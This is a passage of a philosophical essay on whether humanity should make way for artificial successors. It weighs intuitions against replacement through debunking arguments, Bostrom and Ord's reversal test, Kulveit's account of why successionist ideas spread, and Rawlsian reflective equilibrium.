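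Pugh and colleagues consider it an advantage that Cohen did not base his theory on repugnance at enhancement. Yet one of his examples depends on such a reaction. In it, a man replaces the defective parts of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "surely a ghastly scenario". The example mixes attachment with disgust at an open body, which Rozin identified as a common trigger of disgust. The statue is a better test because marble does not provoke disgust.

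Suppose instead that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve*, without harming *David*, and now wants to break her up to make something even better. Pugh and colleagues think the case for letting him is much stronger, because the attachment depends on history and nobody has a history with *Eve*. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of the intuition and prefers one he calls "object-affecting", a name that recalls "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

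Preserving humanity differs from preserving a statue because everyone now alive will die whatever anyone decides, so humanity lasts only if new people keep replacing them. It is more like a language, which lasts only as long as newcomers learn it. Successors who learned human languages and cared about human history would preserve part of what Cohen valued, but not all of it, because he also wanted to preserve humans themselves.

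### What present projects need from the future

Samuel Scheffler approaches the question from the perspective of people alive today. In his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then considers a world like that of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. In this second case nobody dies early, but no new generation is born.

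He expects people in such a world to lose heart. A researcher would see little point in starting on a cancer cure that might take a century, and he thinks even reading and music would lose some of their appeal. He concludes that people's present activities depend more than they realise on the existence of future strangers. Killing cannot explain the despair in the infertile world, though infertility itself harms people who want children.

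Scheffler's cases are about extinction with nobody left afterwards, so they must be changed to bear on succession. Suppose artificial successors inherit the infertile world. The cancer researcher would still lose heart, because machines don't get cancer. A mathematician might not, if the successors went on to prove the theorems she cared about. Someone keeping up a family custom or a religious tradition might want heirs who could take part in it, not just remember it. Successors could therefore rescue some of today's projects, but how many would depend on what the successors cared about.

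The timing of a succession also matters. Scheffler discusses a joke from the film *Annie Hall*, in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will break apart. People laugh because an end billions of years away seems like no reason to skip homework. If the succession took a thousand years, most generations would have plenty of human heirs, and only the last few would face anything like the world Scheffler describes.

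### Changing one feature at a time

| Feature changed | What the writers judge | What the change reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsive or pleasant successors | Williams finds a serious problem even when the aliens are benevolent and good-looking. | Disgust is not needed for an objection. |
| Violent or voluntary | Alexander would fight a fleet that came to kill, but would most willingly accept AIs that did not use force. Shiller defends only a voluntary replacement. | Killing and compulsion account for much of the horror. |
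| Sudden or gradual | Panickssery accepts very slow change that each generation endorses. Cohen finds it ghastly that a man should replace himself bit by bit. | Slowness helps people who care about an unbroken line, but not those who want to keep what exists now. |
| Unconscious or conscious | Alexander thinks the end of consciousness might be a total loss. Pugh and colleagues would save a conscious alien before a permanently unconscious human. | Much of the fear is of an empty universe, and being human counts for little without a mind. |
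| Strangers or descendants | Panickssery rejects kinder strangers but might accept her own simulated descendants. Shiller thinks it irrelevant whether our progeny are silicon. | For some people, loyalty follows descent and not merit. |
| Alien or human values | Alexander is more comfortable with successors who care about art and philosophy. Williams's wise aliens could share moral principles with us and still want us gone. | Shared values make the future seem less pointless, but do not remove the conflict over who should live in it. |

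The comparisons are less tidy than the table makes them look, because the writers often changed several things at once. Alexander's violent aliens differ from his friendly robots in origin as well as methods, and Panickssery's llamas are both strangers and sterilisers. The writers also chose cases that suited their conclusions.

Even so, objections to killing, lack of consent and empty successors seem to explain most of the reaction. These objections are strong ones against many real proposals, and a person can hold them without thinking that humanity must last for ever. They may explain nearly all of Alexander's reaction. If others are like him, many people who recoil from the word "replacement" would accept a peaceful replacement by successors they could respect.

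Panickssery, Cohen and Williams still object, or would have grounds to, after those features are removed. The remaining objection comes from attachment to particular beings because they already exist or are ours. This attachment is closer to the grief and loyalty people feel about a family or a language than to disgust, so Nussbaum's case against disgust does not discredit it. It is also weaker than horror at mass murder. Cohen lets a good enough replacement outweigh it, and Pugh and colleagues rank it below every serious claim of a non-human person.

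People with this attachment to their own kind would recoil from replacement whether or not an impartial judge would call it wrong, so their recoil is almost no evidence of what such a judge would say. But Williams thinks there is no such judge, and Cohen thinks the relationship is itself a reason. A mother's love is no evidence that her son is better than other children, but she still has a special reason to save him. If Williams and Cohen are right, the feeling is part of a relationship that gives humans a reason to object to replacement, rather than evidence of some further fact that makes it wrong. Beings outside that relationship need not share the reason.

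### Can anyone trust intuitions about such strange cases?

People learned their moral intuitions among other humans, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that many of those intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. For example, an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer, fully mature one on the same hardware, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce. Readers may also fail to imagine what a thought experiment stipulates, just as most people who read about Julie and Mark did not believe that their incest was harmless.

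One of Alexander's readers made a more specific objection to his alien fleet thought experiment. A readiness to fight invaders deters later invasions, so people have a reason for the intuition that they should fight when conflicts recur, but not when the conflict can happen only once. This explains why people would want to fight even a hopeless battle, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to fight one they could win.

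Williams replies to the general worry by saying that his fantasy brings out a loyalty people already act on whenever they give someone special consideration simply for being human. They seldom need to put this loyalty into words, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. On this view, the aliens make people notice it.

If strange cases make intuitions unreliable, the problem also affects Shiller's argument for replacement, which extends a principle about climate change to beings with optimal lives. Nobody has encountered such beings either, so readers should be as wary of the intuition that they ought to have the Earth as of the intuition that they ought not to.

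Williams's reply is a good answer to the claim that philosophers invented species loyalty, but it helps less in deciding how far that loyalty extends. A voluntary succession is more like a country's vote to merge with a neighbour than like an invasion. Patriots generally agree about resisting an invasion, but they may disagree bitterly when their compatriots vote for a merger.

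## Debunking arguments, for and against the intuition

Williams's thought experiment about aliens makes people notice how loyal they are to their own species. A successionist can accept that people feel this loyalty but argue that if evolution or habit would have produced it whether or not replacement was wrong, it is a poor reason to think replacement wrong. This is a debunking argument, and opponents of successionism have one too.

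### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person believes that *p*.
2. That process does not track the truth about *p*.
3. So the person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

The second premise is needed because every belief, true or false, has a cause. If someone settles a question by tossing a coin, their belief is unjustified because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls such processes "off track".

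He warns against using the argument carelessly, and his example is Karl Marx, whose theory of alienation has been attributed to a skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Marx gave reasons for the theory, and a critic still has to answer them. The disease would debunk Marx's belief only if it also explained why he found those reasons convincing. Debunking is therefore most damaging when people have run out of reasons and rely on intuition alone, as many do when they object to humanity being peacefully replaced by happy successors.

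A successful debunking argument takes away support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, as when you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red.

### What debunking does to the numbers

In the invented example from the start, people recoiled from 90% of wrong acts and 30% of permissible ones. That ratio of 3 moved someone from even odds that an act was wrong to 75%. Now suppose a bias would make people recoil from replacement 80% of the time even if it were permissible. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and someone who starts at even odds moves only to about 53%.

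| Belief that replacement is wrong, before counting the reaction | Afterwards, with a ratio of 3 | Afterwards, with a ratio of 1.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

No one in the table ends up less confident than they started. Someone who is 90% sure for other reasons, perhaps because they expect the successors to be unconscious, loses almost no confidence when the reaction is debunked.

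The 53% figure is slightly too low if the bias works the same way on wrong acts. To raise the rate of recoil from 30% to 80% for acts that aren't wrong, the bias would have to make people recoil in about 71% of cases regardless of the facts. It would then also raise the rate for wrong acts from 90% to about 97%, which gives a ratio of 1.21 and a belief of 55%. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how often the bias operates.

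### Disgust as a guard against disease

The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, and that societies later used it to enforce their norms and keep outsiders at a distance. A defence against disease works best if it is oversensitive. Suppose refusing good food does 1 unit of harm and eating contaminated food does 100. It is then better to refuse anything with more than about a 1% chance of being contaminated, so most refusals will be mistakes. If disgust is often wrong about germs, which it evolved to detect, there is little reason to trust it about the future of humanity.

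The weak point in Kelly's argument is its causal premise. Jaquet mentions in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* that Victor Kumar and Joshua May have challenged it, because evidence that something influences a belief doesn't show that it is the belief's main cause. The experiments with bad smells and bitter drinks support their objection, since the disgust made little or no difference to what people condemned. Kelly's account therefore debunks only the part of an objection to replacement that would disappear if the disgust did, and for most people that part is probably small.

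Jussi Niemelä offers a different explanation in *What Puts the ‘Yuck’ in the Yuck Factor?* (2011), which attacks Kass's view of repugnance. According to Cook's summary in *Yelping at the yuck factor*, Niemelä thinks people rely on "folk biology", a set of ready-made expectations about how living things behave. Cloning seems strange because it is mechanical and asexual, which violates these expectations, and people who want to cause fear and disgust can exploit this strangeness. Niemelä regards the yuck factor as the rationalisation of superstitions.

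Niemelä's account suits succession better than Kelly's does, because machines violate folk biology but don't rot. An artificial mind would have no parents and could exist in a thousand copies. But people find many things strange, such as deep-sea fish, without thinking them wrong, so Niemelä needs something more to explain the condemnation. Artificial minds would also be as strange living beside us as replacing us. Someone who would welcome them as neighbours but still objects to replacement must be objecting to something other than their strangeness.

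### Loyalty to the group

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet argues against the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He attributes it largely to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group. On his account, people identify a socially important division, sort individuals by visible markers such as language or skin colour, and then favour their own side. The division can be trivial. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel split people into two groups at random, told them the split was random, and had them allocate money to other participants. People accepted less money for their own group if this kept it ahead of the other group.

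People seem to treat animals as another outgroup. In one of six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, British participants matched names with words such as "pet", "wild", "person" and "citizen", and linked the animal words with French names more often than with English ones.

Jaquet gives two reasons for thinking that tribalism doesn't track the truth. The first is that it evolved because it helped people cooperate within tribes, and it would have helped them whether or not outsiders mattered less. The second is that it has produced many false beliefs, especially racist ones. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory about evolution and morality, and almost everyone accepts the example of racism.

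Jaquet's argument is about animals, and it weakens when applied to successors. He says telling humans from other creatures is easy because nobody meets a borderline case. Posthumans would be borderline cases, and people might count them as "us", in which case tribalism would favour them. People can also oppose replacement without holding the belief he attacks. A woman might care about an android's pain as much as her own and still deny that she should forgo children to make room for androids who don't yet exist.

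Tribalism also doesn't explain every kind of loyalty. Panickssery is attached to her relatives and descendants, which Jaquet would attribute to kin altruism, the evolved tendency to help one's family, and the history of racism is not evidence against a parent's love. Jaquet replies that kin altruism evolved too, so the beliefs it produces may also be unjustified. But this reply relies on the argument from evolution, the more disputed of his two reasons.

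### Beliefs that make life comfortable

Jaquet's other explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and they can escape the conflict by deciding that animals matter less. Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three studies. In one, meat-eaters read either an ethical or a health-based case against meat, then rated their agreement with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals". In all three, people who had been reminded of the harm to animals agreed more with the speciesist statements.

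Reading about the harm had a modest effect. *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* (Hill and Bertrand 2020) reports averages of 3.6 to 3.8 for the comparison groups and 3.8 to 4.2 for the groups that read about the harm. The 81 vegetarians in the study averaged about 2. Jaquet takes the gap between vegetarians and meat-eaters as a sign that dissonance is the main cause of the belief.

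Hill and Bertrand disagree. They imagine a survey before the American Civil War in which slave owners agree with racist statements and other people only "rather disagree". Owning slaves might have strengthened the owners' racism, but the others' mild disagreement would suggest that racism had another source as well. Similarly, a vegetarian who rejects the claim that human interests should *always* come first may still think that they sometimes should. If so, something other than eating meat leads people to put humans first, and the studies don't show that this other cause is unrelated to whether the belief is true.

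Researchers could run a similar experiment on people who use AI heavily. If AI systems could suffer, their users would find it convenient to believe that the suffering didn't matter. The many Americans in the AIMS survey who want AI to be subservient have an obvious motive to believe this. But that motive would debunk indifference to machines, not opposition to replacement, because believing that humanity should continue doesn't excuse anything people now do to a chatbot.

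Jaquet suggests subtracting the influence of tribalism and dissonance from a person's confidence that humans matter more. If someone is 80% confident and each cause contributes 20 points, the justified confidence is at most 40%. This calculation is too simple, because causes overlap and either one might have been enough by itself. It can also leave a person thinking the belief is probably false, which removing support should not do on its own. Jaquet answers that other intuitions then outweigh the belief, such as the intuition that it would be wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals. That may settle how to treat successors who already exist, but it gives no reason to create them and then die out.

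### Survival and kin

Besides tribalism, natural selection favored caring about staying alive and raising young, because creatures that did so left more descendants. A successionist can therefore say that humans would be horrified by the end of their line whether or not it was bad. Parfit thought that such an explanation undermines only the appeal to agreement. If evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is justified. Kahane thinks the explanation can undermine more than that, because if a belief is supported only by an intuition, debunking the intuition leaves the belief unjustified too.

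The best-known use of this strategy concerns runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it kills one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people recoil from the push because humans evolved an aversion to close-range violence, which is ancient. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer asks why it should matter morally that a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Singer and Greene conclude that people should distrust such reactions and pay more attention to consequences.

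The philosopher Sharon Street applies the argument to values in general. She poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks moral truths are independent of human attitudes. They can say that natural selection led people towards those truths, which is hard to support scientifically. Or they can say that selection had nothing to do with those truths, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were right. Charles Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

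Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, not that all our values are mistaken. On her view, there is no independent truth about value for evolution to have missed. This is a problem for a successionist who wants to use her argument. If humans still cared about the survival of their species after careful reflection, this attachment would not be an error, and it would help determine what was valuable for them. But someone like Sutton, who seems to feel little of it, might not be making an error either.

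Kahane notes that debunking arguments work only against people who believe in independent moral truths. Williams did not believe in such truths, so he had no reason to be persuaded by these arguments.

Natural selection also explains some parts of the horror better than others. It readily explains why people dread the death of their own children, but much less obviously why they care about strangers a thousand years from now, since an ancestor who neglected his family for the sake of the distant future would have had fewer descendants. People may have extended their concern for family to these strangers through imagination or argument. If so, the successionist has to show that this extension is unreliable too.

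### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Another possible source of the intuition is status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a very reliable supply and some with a poor one. About 60% of each group chose to keep the reliability and price they already had, and only about 6% chose what the other group had. It is unlikely that so many customers in both groups already happened to have the option that suited them best.

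The test that Bostrom and Ord propose was designed for debates about raising human intelligence. It works like this:

1. Take a change to some quantity that people think would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If people say yes, ask why the present amount should happen to be better than a little more or a little less.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

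People who think higher intelligence would do harm usually think lower intelligence would too. It would be surprising if the present human average were exactly right.

To run the test on succession, we need a quantity that can be raised or lowered. The wisdom and happiness of whoever inhabits the Earth is a better choice than the number of artificial minds with full moral standing, which can't go any lower if it is now zero. Successionists propose to raise wisdom and happiness by replacing us, so the reversal would be to replace us with cheerful but simpler creatures, perhaps something like *Australopithecus*. Most opponents of succession would reject that as well, and they would then have to explain why the human level should be the best one.

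Opponents of replacement can give a good answer to the reversal test: they object to the exchange, not to a change in the level of intelligence or happiness. A mother who refuses to swap her child for either a cleverer or a duller one doesn't think her child has the ideal intelligence. We can check whether this is the opponents' objection by asking if they would be glad for living people to become wiser and happier, since that replaces nobody. If they would, the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. If they would refuse that change too, they need to explain why.

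Bostrom and Ord partly allow for this answer. In another experiment they discuss, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to trade. They accept that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational. But they add that someone judging whether an outcome is good overall should do more than report a liking. Cohen would reply that keeping a valuable thing can be the right response to its value. The test can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether attachment gives people a reason to keep what they have.

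Bostrom and Ord consider four other ways to answer the test, and they suit succession to different degrees:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. This is a weak defence, since evolution favours reproduction and not happiness.
- The cost of changing may outweigh the benefit. A few lonely final generations would be a real cost, but the better lives might go on for millions of years.
- The change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected gains, so the possible losses have to outweigh them. That is easier to argue for succession than for a modest rise in intelligence, because nobody could undo it.
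- Perhaps people have duties only to those who exist already or will exist whatever they decide. This answer fits succession very well, because the successors would exist only if people chose to create them. Bostrom and Ord themselves find very large enhancements more troublesome on such a view, since a person might change so much that she became somebody else.

Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. The best level is unlikely to be very close to the present one, but it is quite possible that it lies somewhere between humans and godlike machines. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought. The test would be more informative about each small step of a gradual succession, where an opponent would have to say why people should stop at that point.

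Bostrom and Ord also have a "double" version of the test. Suppose that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy restores their intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

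A version for succession might involve a pollutant that makes human lives steadily worse. People respond by having artificial children, who live as well as humans used to, and the last humans die out. When the pollutant clears, the artificial people become happier than humans ever were. Few of us would ask them to die out so that humanity could be restored from frozen embryos. But it doesn't follow that humanity should have made way for them without the pollutant, because by the time it clears the artificial people already exist and have lives and attachments of their own. In the water case, the same people are there throughout, so the two situations can be compared directly. Here, anyone who thinks that existing beings have a special claim can consistently side with the humans before the change and with the artificial people after it, though this view favours whoever happens to exist at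 the time.

### Where the debunking stops

The main objection to debunking the intuition is that the same method threatens the values behind the case for replacement. Evolution explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they love their children, since an animal that didn't mind injury would not have survived long. Kahane argues that if the method discredits loyalty, it also discredits the belief that pleasure is good and pain bad. Without that belief, the better lives of the successors Shiller describes would be no reason to create them.

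Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolutionary debunking arguments fail against one principle, universal benevolence, which holds that everyone's good matters equally. They argue that evolution can explain why people favour themselves and their relatives but not why anyone would accept this principle. Genes that made people care about all strangers equally would not have spread, so people must have reached the principle by reasoning.

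Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer by imagining a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him that his garden is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting all of it is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's family, extending that concern to everybody by reasoning doesn't make it credible again. Kahane argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. Either their evolutionary argument against partiality works and they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, or they can defend that conviction and the argument fails.

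A utilitarian might say that people know pain is bad by feeling it, so this belief needs no support from intuition. That is plausible for one's own pain while it lasts, but it gives less support to the claim that humanity should give way to beings who don't yet exist, because nobody can feel the value of a life that hasn't begun.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's defense against debunking is also available to their opponents. Concern for the survival of humanity in a thousand years would not have helped anyone's genes to spread either. If impartial benevolence deserves trust because evolution can't explain it, this concern seems to deserve trust too. And if Kahane is right about the grass, both are vulnerable to debunking, because both extend feelings that evolution does explain.

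Jaquet accepts that an argument which debunked every moral belief would be useless to him. He thinks the general ability to make moral judgements may be a by-product of intelligence. Michael Huemer compares it to the ability to see stars, which didn't help our ancestors but came with the ability to see things on Earth. Jaquet also thinks the evidence that tribalism is unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that all moral thinking is. Limiting the debunking argument to tribalism is reasonable, but only because of tribalism's poor record. The limited argument can be used against the dislike of machines for being outsiders, but it doesn't affect most other objections to replacement.

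### The moral premise inside the argument

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, makes a different criticism of Greene and Singer. He sets aside the argument that emotions are bad and reasoning is good, since emotions may help people notice what matters. He also rejects the claim that the emotional reactions are crude rules of thumb, because nobody can call a rule unreliable without knowing the right answers. He finds implausible Singer's suggestion that evolution produced the footbridge reaction but not concern for consequences.

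The remaining argument is that the footbridge reaction responds to something morally irrelevant, namely whether the harm is "up close and personal". Berker points out that calling this irrelevant is a moral judgement, which no brain scan could establish. Once somebody has made that judgement, the scans and the evolutionary history add nothing to the argument, and someone who thinks closeness matters will not accept the premise.

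He also doubts that people are responding to closeness. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people who are sitting on a giant turntable. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will crush someone else. This is a very personal way to kill, yet Kamm judges it permissible.

Both criticisms apply to succession. A debunker may say that people object to successors because they aren't human, and that this is irrelevant. But Williams and the successionists disagree about whether it is irrelevant. People may also be responding to something other than whether successors are human, since Panickssery would accept descendants who were no longer human and reject virtuous llamas.

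The philosopher Regina Rini argues that the difficulty repeats. To say that a psychological process doesn't track moral truth, a debunker has to rely on some moral judgement. That judgement also has a psychological cause, and deciding whether that cause tracks the truth requires a further moral judgement. Rini thinks a debunker can't simply stop at one of these judgements after refusing to let the other side do so.

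In practice, people can stop at a judgement both sides share. Suppose an experiment found that people objected to replacement by successors with metallic voices but not by identical successors with pleasant ones. Everyone would agree that the voice is irrelevant, and they would have learned something about their own reaction. Psychology is useful here because it can find the cause of the reaction, while the moral judgement rests on a premise nobody disputes. The mind-uploading studies tested for a cause of this kind by varying where the scientist's mind ended up.

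### Debunking the successionists

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, applies the method to the other side. He asks why successionist ideas spread, leaving aside whether they are true, though he says he thinks them false and dangerous. His explanation is again cognitive dissonance. Most people who build advanced AI keep building it despite knowing the argument that it could escape human control, but almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. He also cites grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, a wish to be on the winning side of history, and long experience of technology making life better.

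An idea that relieves this tension will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it by letting AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks it draws on ideas that were already popular. Some belittle humanity, as when Faggella calls "dumb apes forever" a dumb ending for life on Earth. Others present AIs as children who should naturally inherit the world, or the replacement of humanity as inevitable. He admits that builders have other ways to feel better, such as believing that the risk is low or that it is best for good people to build it first.

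Kulveit's causal premise has less evidence behind it than Jaquet's. Jaquet ran experiments, while Kulveit offers a plausible story and some quotations. One reader objected that most successionists have never felt the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume that progress is good and don't consider the downside. But researchers could test the story by interviewing people when they start a job and again a few years later. If the tension is strongest close to the work, as Kulveit says, people who join an AI company should become more successionist, and more so than similar people who join a bank.

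Even if Kulveit is right, his explanation doesn't account for everything successionists believe. Utilitarians held views like Shiller's moral premise long before anyone felt guilty about building AI, so guilt can't be the source of those views. The explanation applies more to factual judgements that builders have a motive to make, such as that their machines will be conscious and kind, or that nobody could stop the process. It also applies to the pride that Sutton recommends.

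### Whether the two cancel

Another reader complained that someone could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread. Opponents of replacement do have a motive to believe their view, because it is comforting to think that they and their children matter most and to see themselves as defenders of humanity against a reckless industry.

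If both debunking arguments succeeded completely, horror and enthusiasm would each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and everyone would return to what they believed on other grounds. But the arguments might succeed only partly, and to different degrees. Suppose that horror multiplies the odds that replacement is wrong by 3 and enthusiasm divides them by 3, so that someone who starts at even odds stays there. If debunking reduces horror's factor to 1.125 but enthusiasm's only to 1.5, the odds become 1.125 / 1.5, or 0.75, and the person's credence that replacement is wrong falls to 43%. If the reductions were swapped, it would rise to 57%. The arguments cancel only if they are about equally strong, and nobody has measured the strength of either.

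Debunking also affects the two sides differently. Horror at replacement is often a bare intuition, so a person who loses confidence in it may have little left to support their view. Successionists more often have an argument, and explaining why they like it doesn't refute it. However, some of the argument's premises are intuitions, and Kahane's point about pain and pleasure applies to those. Opponents also have arguments, about consent and about whether machines would be conscious, and explaining their horror doesn't answer these.

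Views that go against a person's motives are harder to debunk. An AI developer who thinks replacement would be wrong isn't relieving the tension Kulveit describes, and a parent of young children who thinks it would be right isn't obeying an instinct to protect her family. Their opinions deserve somewhat more weight than those of people who believe what suits them. Still, both may have other motives, since the developer may enjoy being the conscientious one in the company and the parent may fear seeming prejudiced.

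## Whether reflective equilibrium can keep the intuition

Debunking can weaken intuitions on both sides of the argument about replacement, but people still have to weigh what is left of the horror against what is left of the case for happier successors. Moral philosophers usually do this by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

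### How the method works

John Rawls published an early version of reflective equilibrium in 1951 and the best-known version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The method starts from considered judgements, the moral judgements a person makes calmly, with adequate information and without a distorting personal stake. The person then looks for principles that explain these judgements and extend them to new cases. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person can revise either one. The person reaches equilibrium when neither the principles nor the judgements need further revision.

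Suppose a woman thinks that it is wrong to ruin the climate for later generations, that a being's happiness matters whatever the being is made of, and that humanity should not die out to make room for happier machines. The principle "bring about the future with the most wellbeing" explains her judgements about climate and happiness but contradicts the one about humanity. She can give up that judgement, or she can amend the principle by adding that there is value in preserving what already exists, as Cohen did. If she amends it, she has to test the new principle on other cases. If it implies that our ape ancestors would have done better to stay as they were, she may want to revise it again.

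Rawls described a narrow and a wide form of reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in a 1979 article. In narrow equilibrium, the woman finds principles that match her starting judgements and changes only a few of them, so she ends up with a tidier version of what she already thought. In wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as psychology and personal identity. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

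Background theories strongly affect judgements about succession. If the woman came to believe that a person survives a gradual upload, she might decide that a world of uploaded people was still a human world, and her judgement about humanity would no longer apply to it. If she came to believe that no machine can be conscious, she could keep her judgement without amending the principle, because machine successors would have no wellbeing.

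To prevent circular reasoning, Daniels added the condition that a background theory must have some support apart from the judgements it is supposed to back up. Suppose the woman defends her judgement by saying that human beings have a unique dignity, but believes this only because replacement seems wrong to her. The theory then adds no support to her judgement. A successionist would make the same mistake by deciding, only because replacement sounds attractive, that belonging to a species is morally irrelevant.

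### Whether the reaction passes Rawls's filter

Rawls let only some judgements into the process. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) describes a competent moral judge, who needs only normal intelligence but must know the facts of the case and the usual consequences of common actions. In 1971 Rawls excluded judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, stand to gain or lose, or have little confidence in what they are saying.

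Repugnance at its height fails this test, since someone who is recoiling isn't calm. But people can recoil from the idea of replacement, calm down, and find a week later that they still judge it wrong. The test excludes the recoil but may admit the later judgement. It treats enthusiasm the same way, so an excited member of Faggella's audience should also calm down before deciding whether humanity should give way to a successor.

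The condition about personal stakes is harder to apply. Huemer (2008) points out in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that a criminal court would never let the friends or relatives of the accused serve on the jury. Everyone who could judge whether humanity should continue is in a similar position to those relatives. Some successionists also have a stake, because they hope to upload themselves or because they work for companies that would build the successors. If Rawls's filter excluded all these people, hardly anyone would be left to judge. But people's stakes depend on the kind of succession they are judging. If the last humans die in a thousand years, nobody alive today stands to lose their life or property.

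Edward suggests a way round the problem in reply to an example from the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. A person of colour has an interest in racial discrimination being wrong, so the filter seems to exclude the judgement that it is. Edward answers that the person can start from judgements in which they have less at stake, such as that a university was wrong to fire a man for a tattoo that had nothing to do with his job. The principles that explain this judgement will also condemn racial discrimination.

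The same move works for succession. We can imagine a gentle, intelligent species on a distant planet that could die out and leave its world to happier machines. Humans would have nothing to gain or lose either way. If someone thinks this species could reasonably refuse, their judgement passes the filter, and a principle that explains it will probably cover humanity too. Someone who thinks the aliens ought to step aside but humans ought not should recognise that their objection depends on partiality, though Williams would not find that embarrassing.

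Rawls's knowledge requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. Succession isn't a common action, and nobody knows its usual consequences. People can still judge a case with stipulated facts, provided they can believe those facts. But their judgement is then about the imagined case, and they need further evidence to apply it to anything a company is likely to build.

Philosophers disagree about whether to exclude hesitant judgements. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of the wide form, drops the requirement that judgements be confident. That seems right for succession, about which many thoughtful people are unsure. Admitting only confident judgements would limit the process to the people most horrified by replacement and those most enthusiastic about it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* also concedes that the remaining requirements are undemanding and often leave contradictory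 judgements in place. A person's calm opposition to replacement and calm support for it can both meet them, and the person then has to decide between the two.

### Reflecting on repugnance

Roache and Clarke (2009), in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, ask what people should do with such feelings. They discuss human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above the normal level. Bioconservatives think enhancement is intrinsically wrong and want to ban or severely restrict it, while bioliberals would generally allow it. Roache and Clarke think the two camps have reached an impasse because bioconservatives ask everyone to honour a feeling about human nature that bioliberals don't share. Francis Fukuyama, for example, bases human dignity on what he calls "Factor X", but admits there is no simple answer to what it is.

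Roache and Clarke reject both Kass's deference to repugnance and Peter Singer's proposal to do without moral intuitions. They answer Kass's charge that analytic philosophers ignore feeling with an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that music lovers have connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. It seems outrageous to say that you must stay. Thomson used this intuition against a plausible argument that abortion is wrong because the right to life always outweighs the right to control one's body. If an intuition can defeat that argument, one could in principle defeat Shiller's argument for replacement.

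They also say that an intuition may mislead if it is obviously false, inconsistent, hard to put into words, at odds with the person's more basic beliefs, or about a situation far from everyday life. The intuition against replacement is about an unusual situation, and many people struggle to explain it. But that struggle is a weak sign that the intuition misleads, because it counts against Kass only if he is wrong that people can perceive more than they can say. The opposing intuition, that humanity should make way, is about an equally unusual situation.

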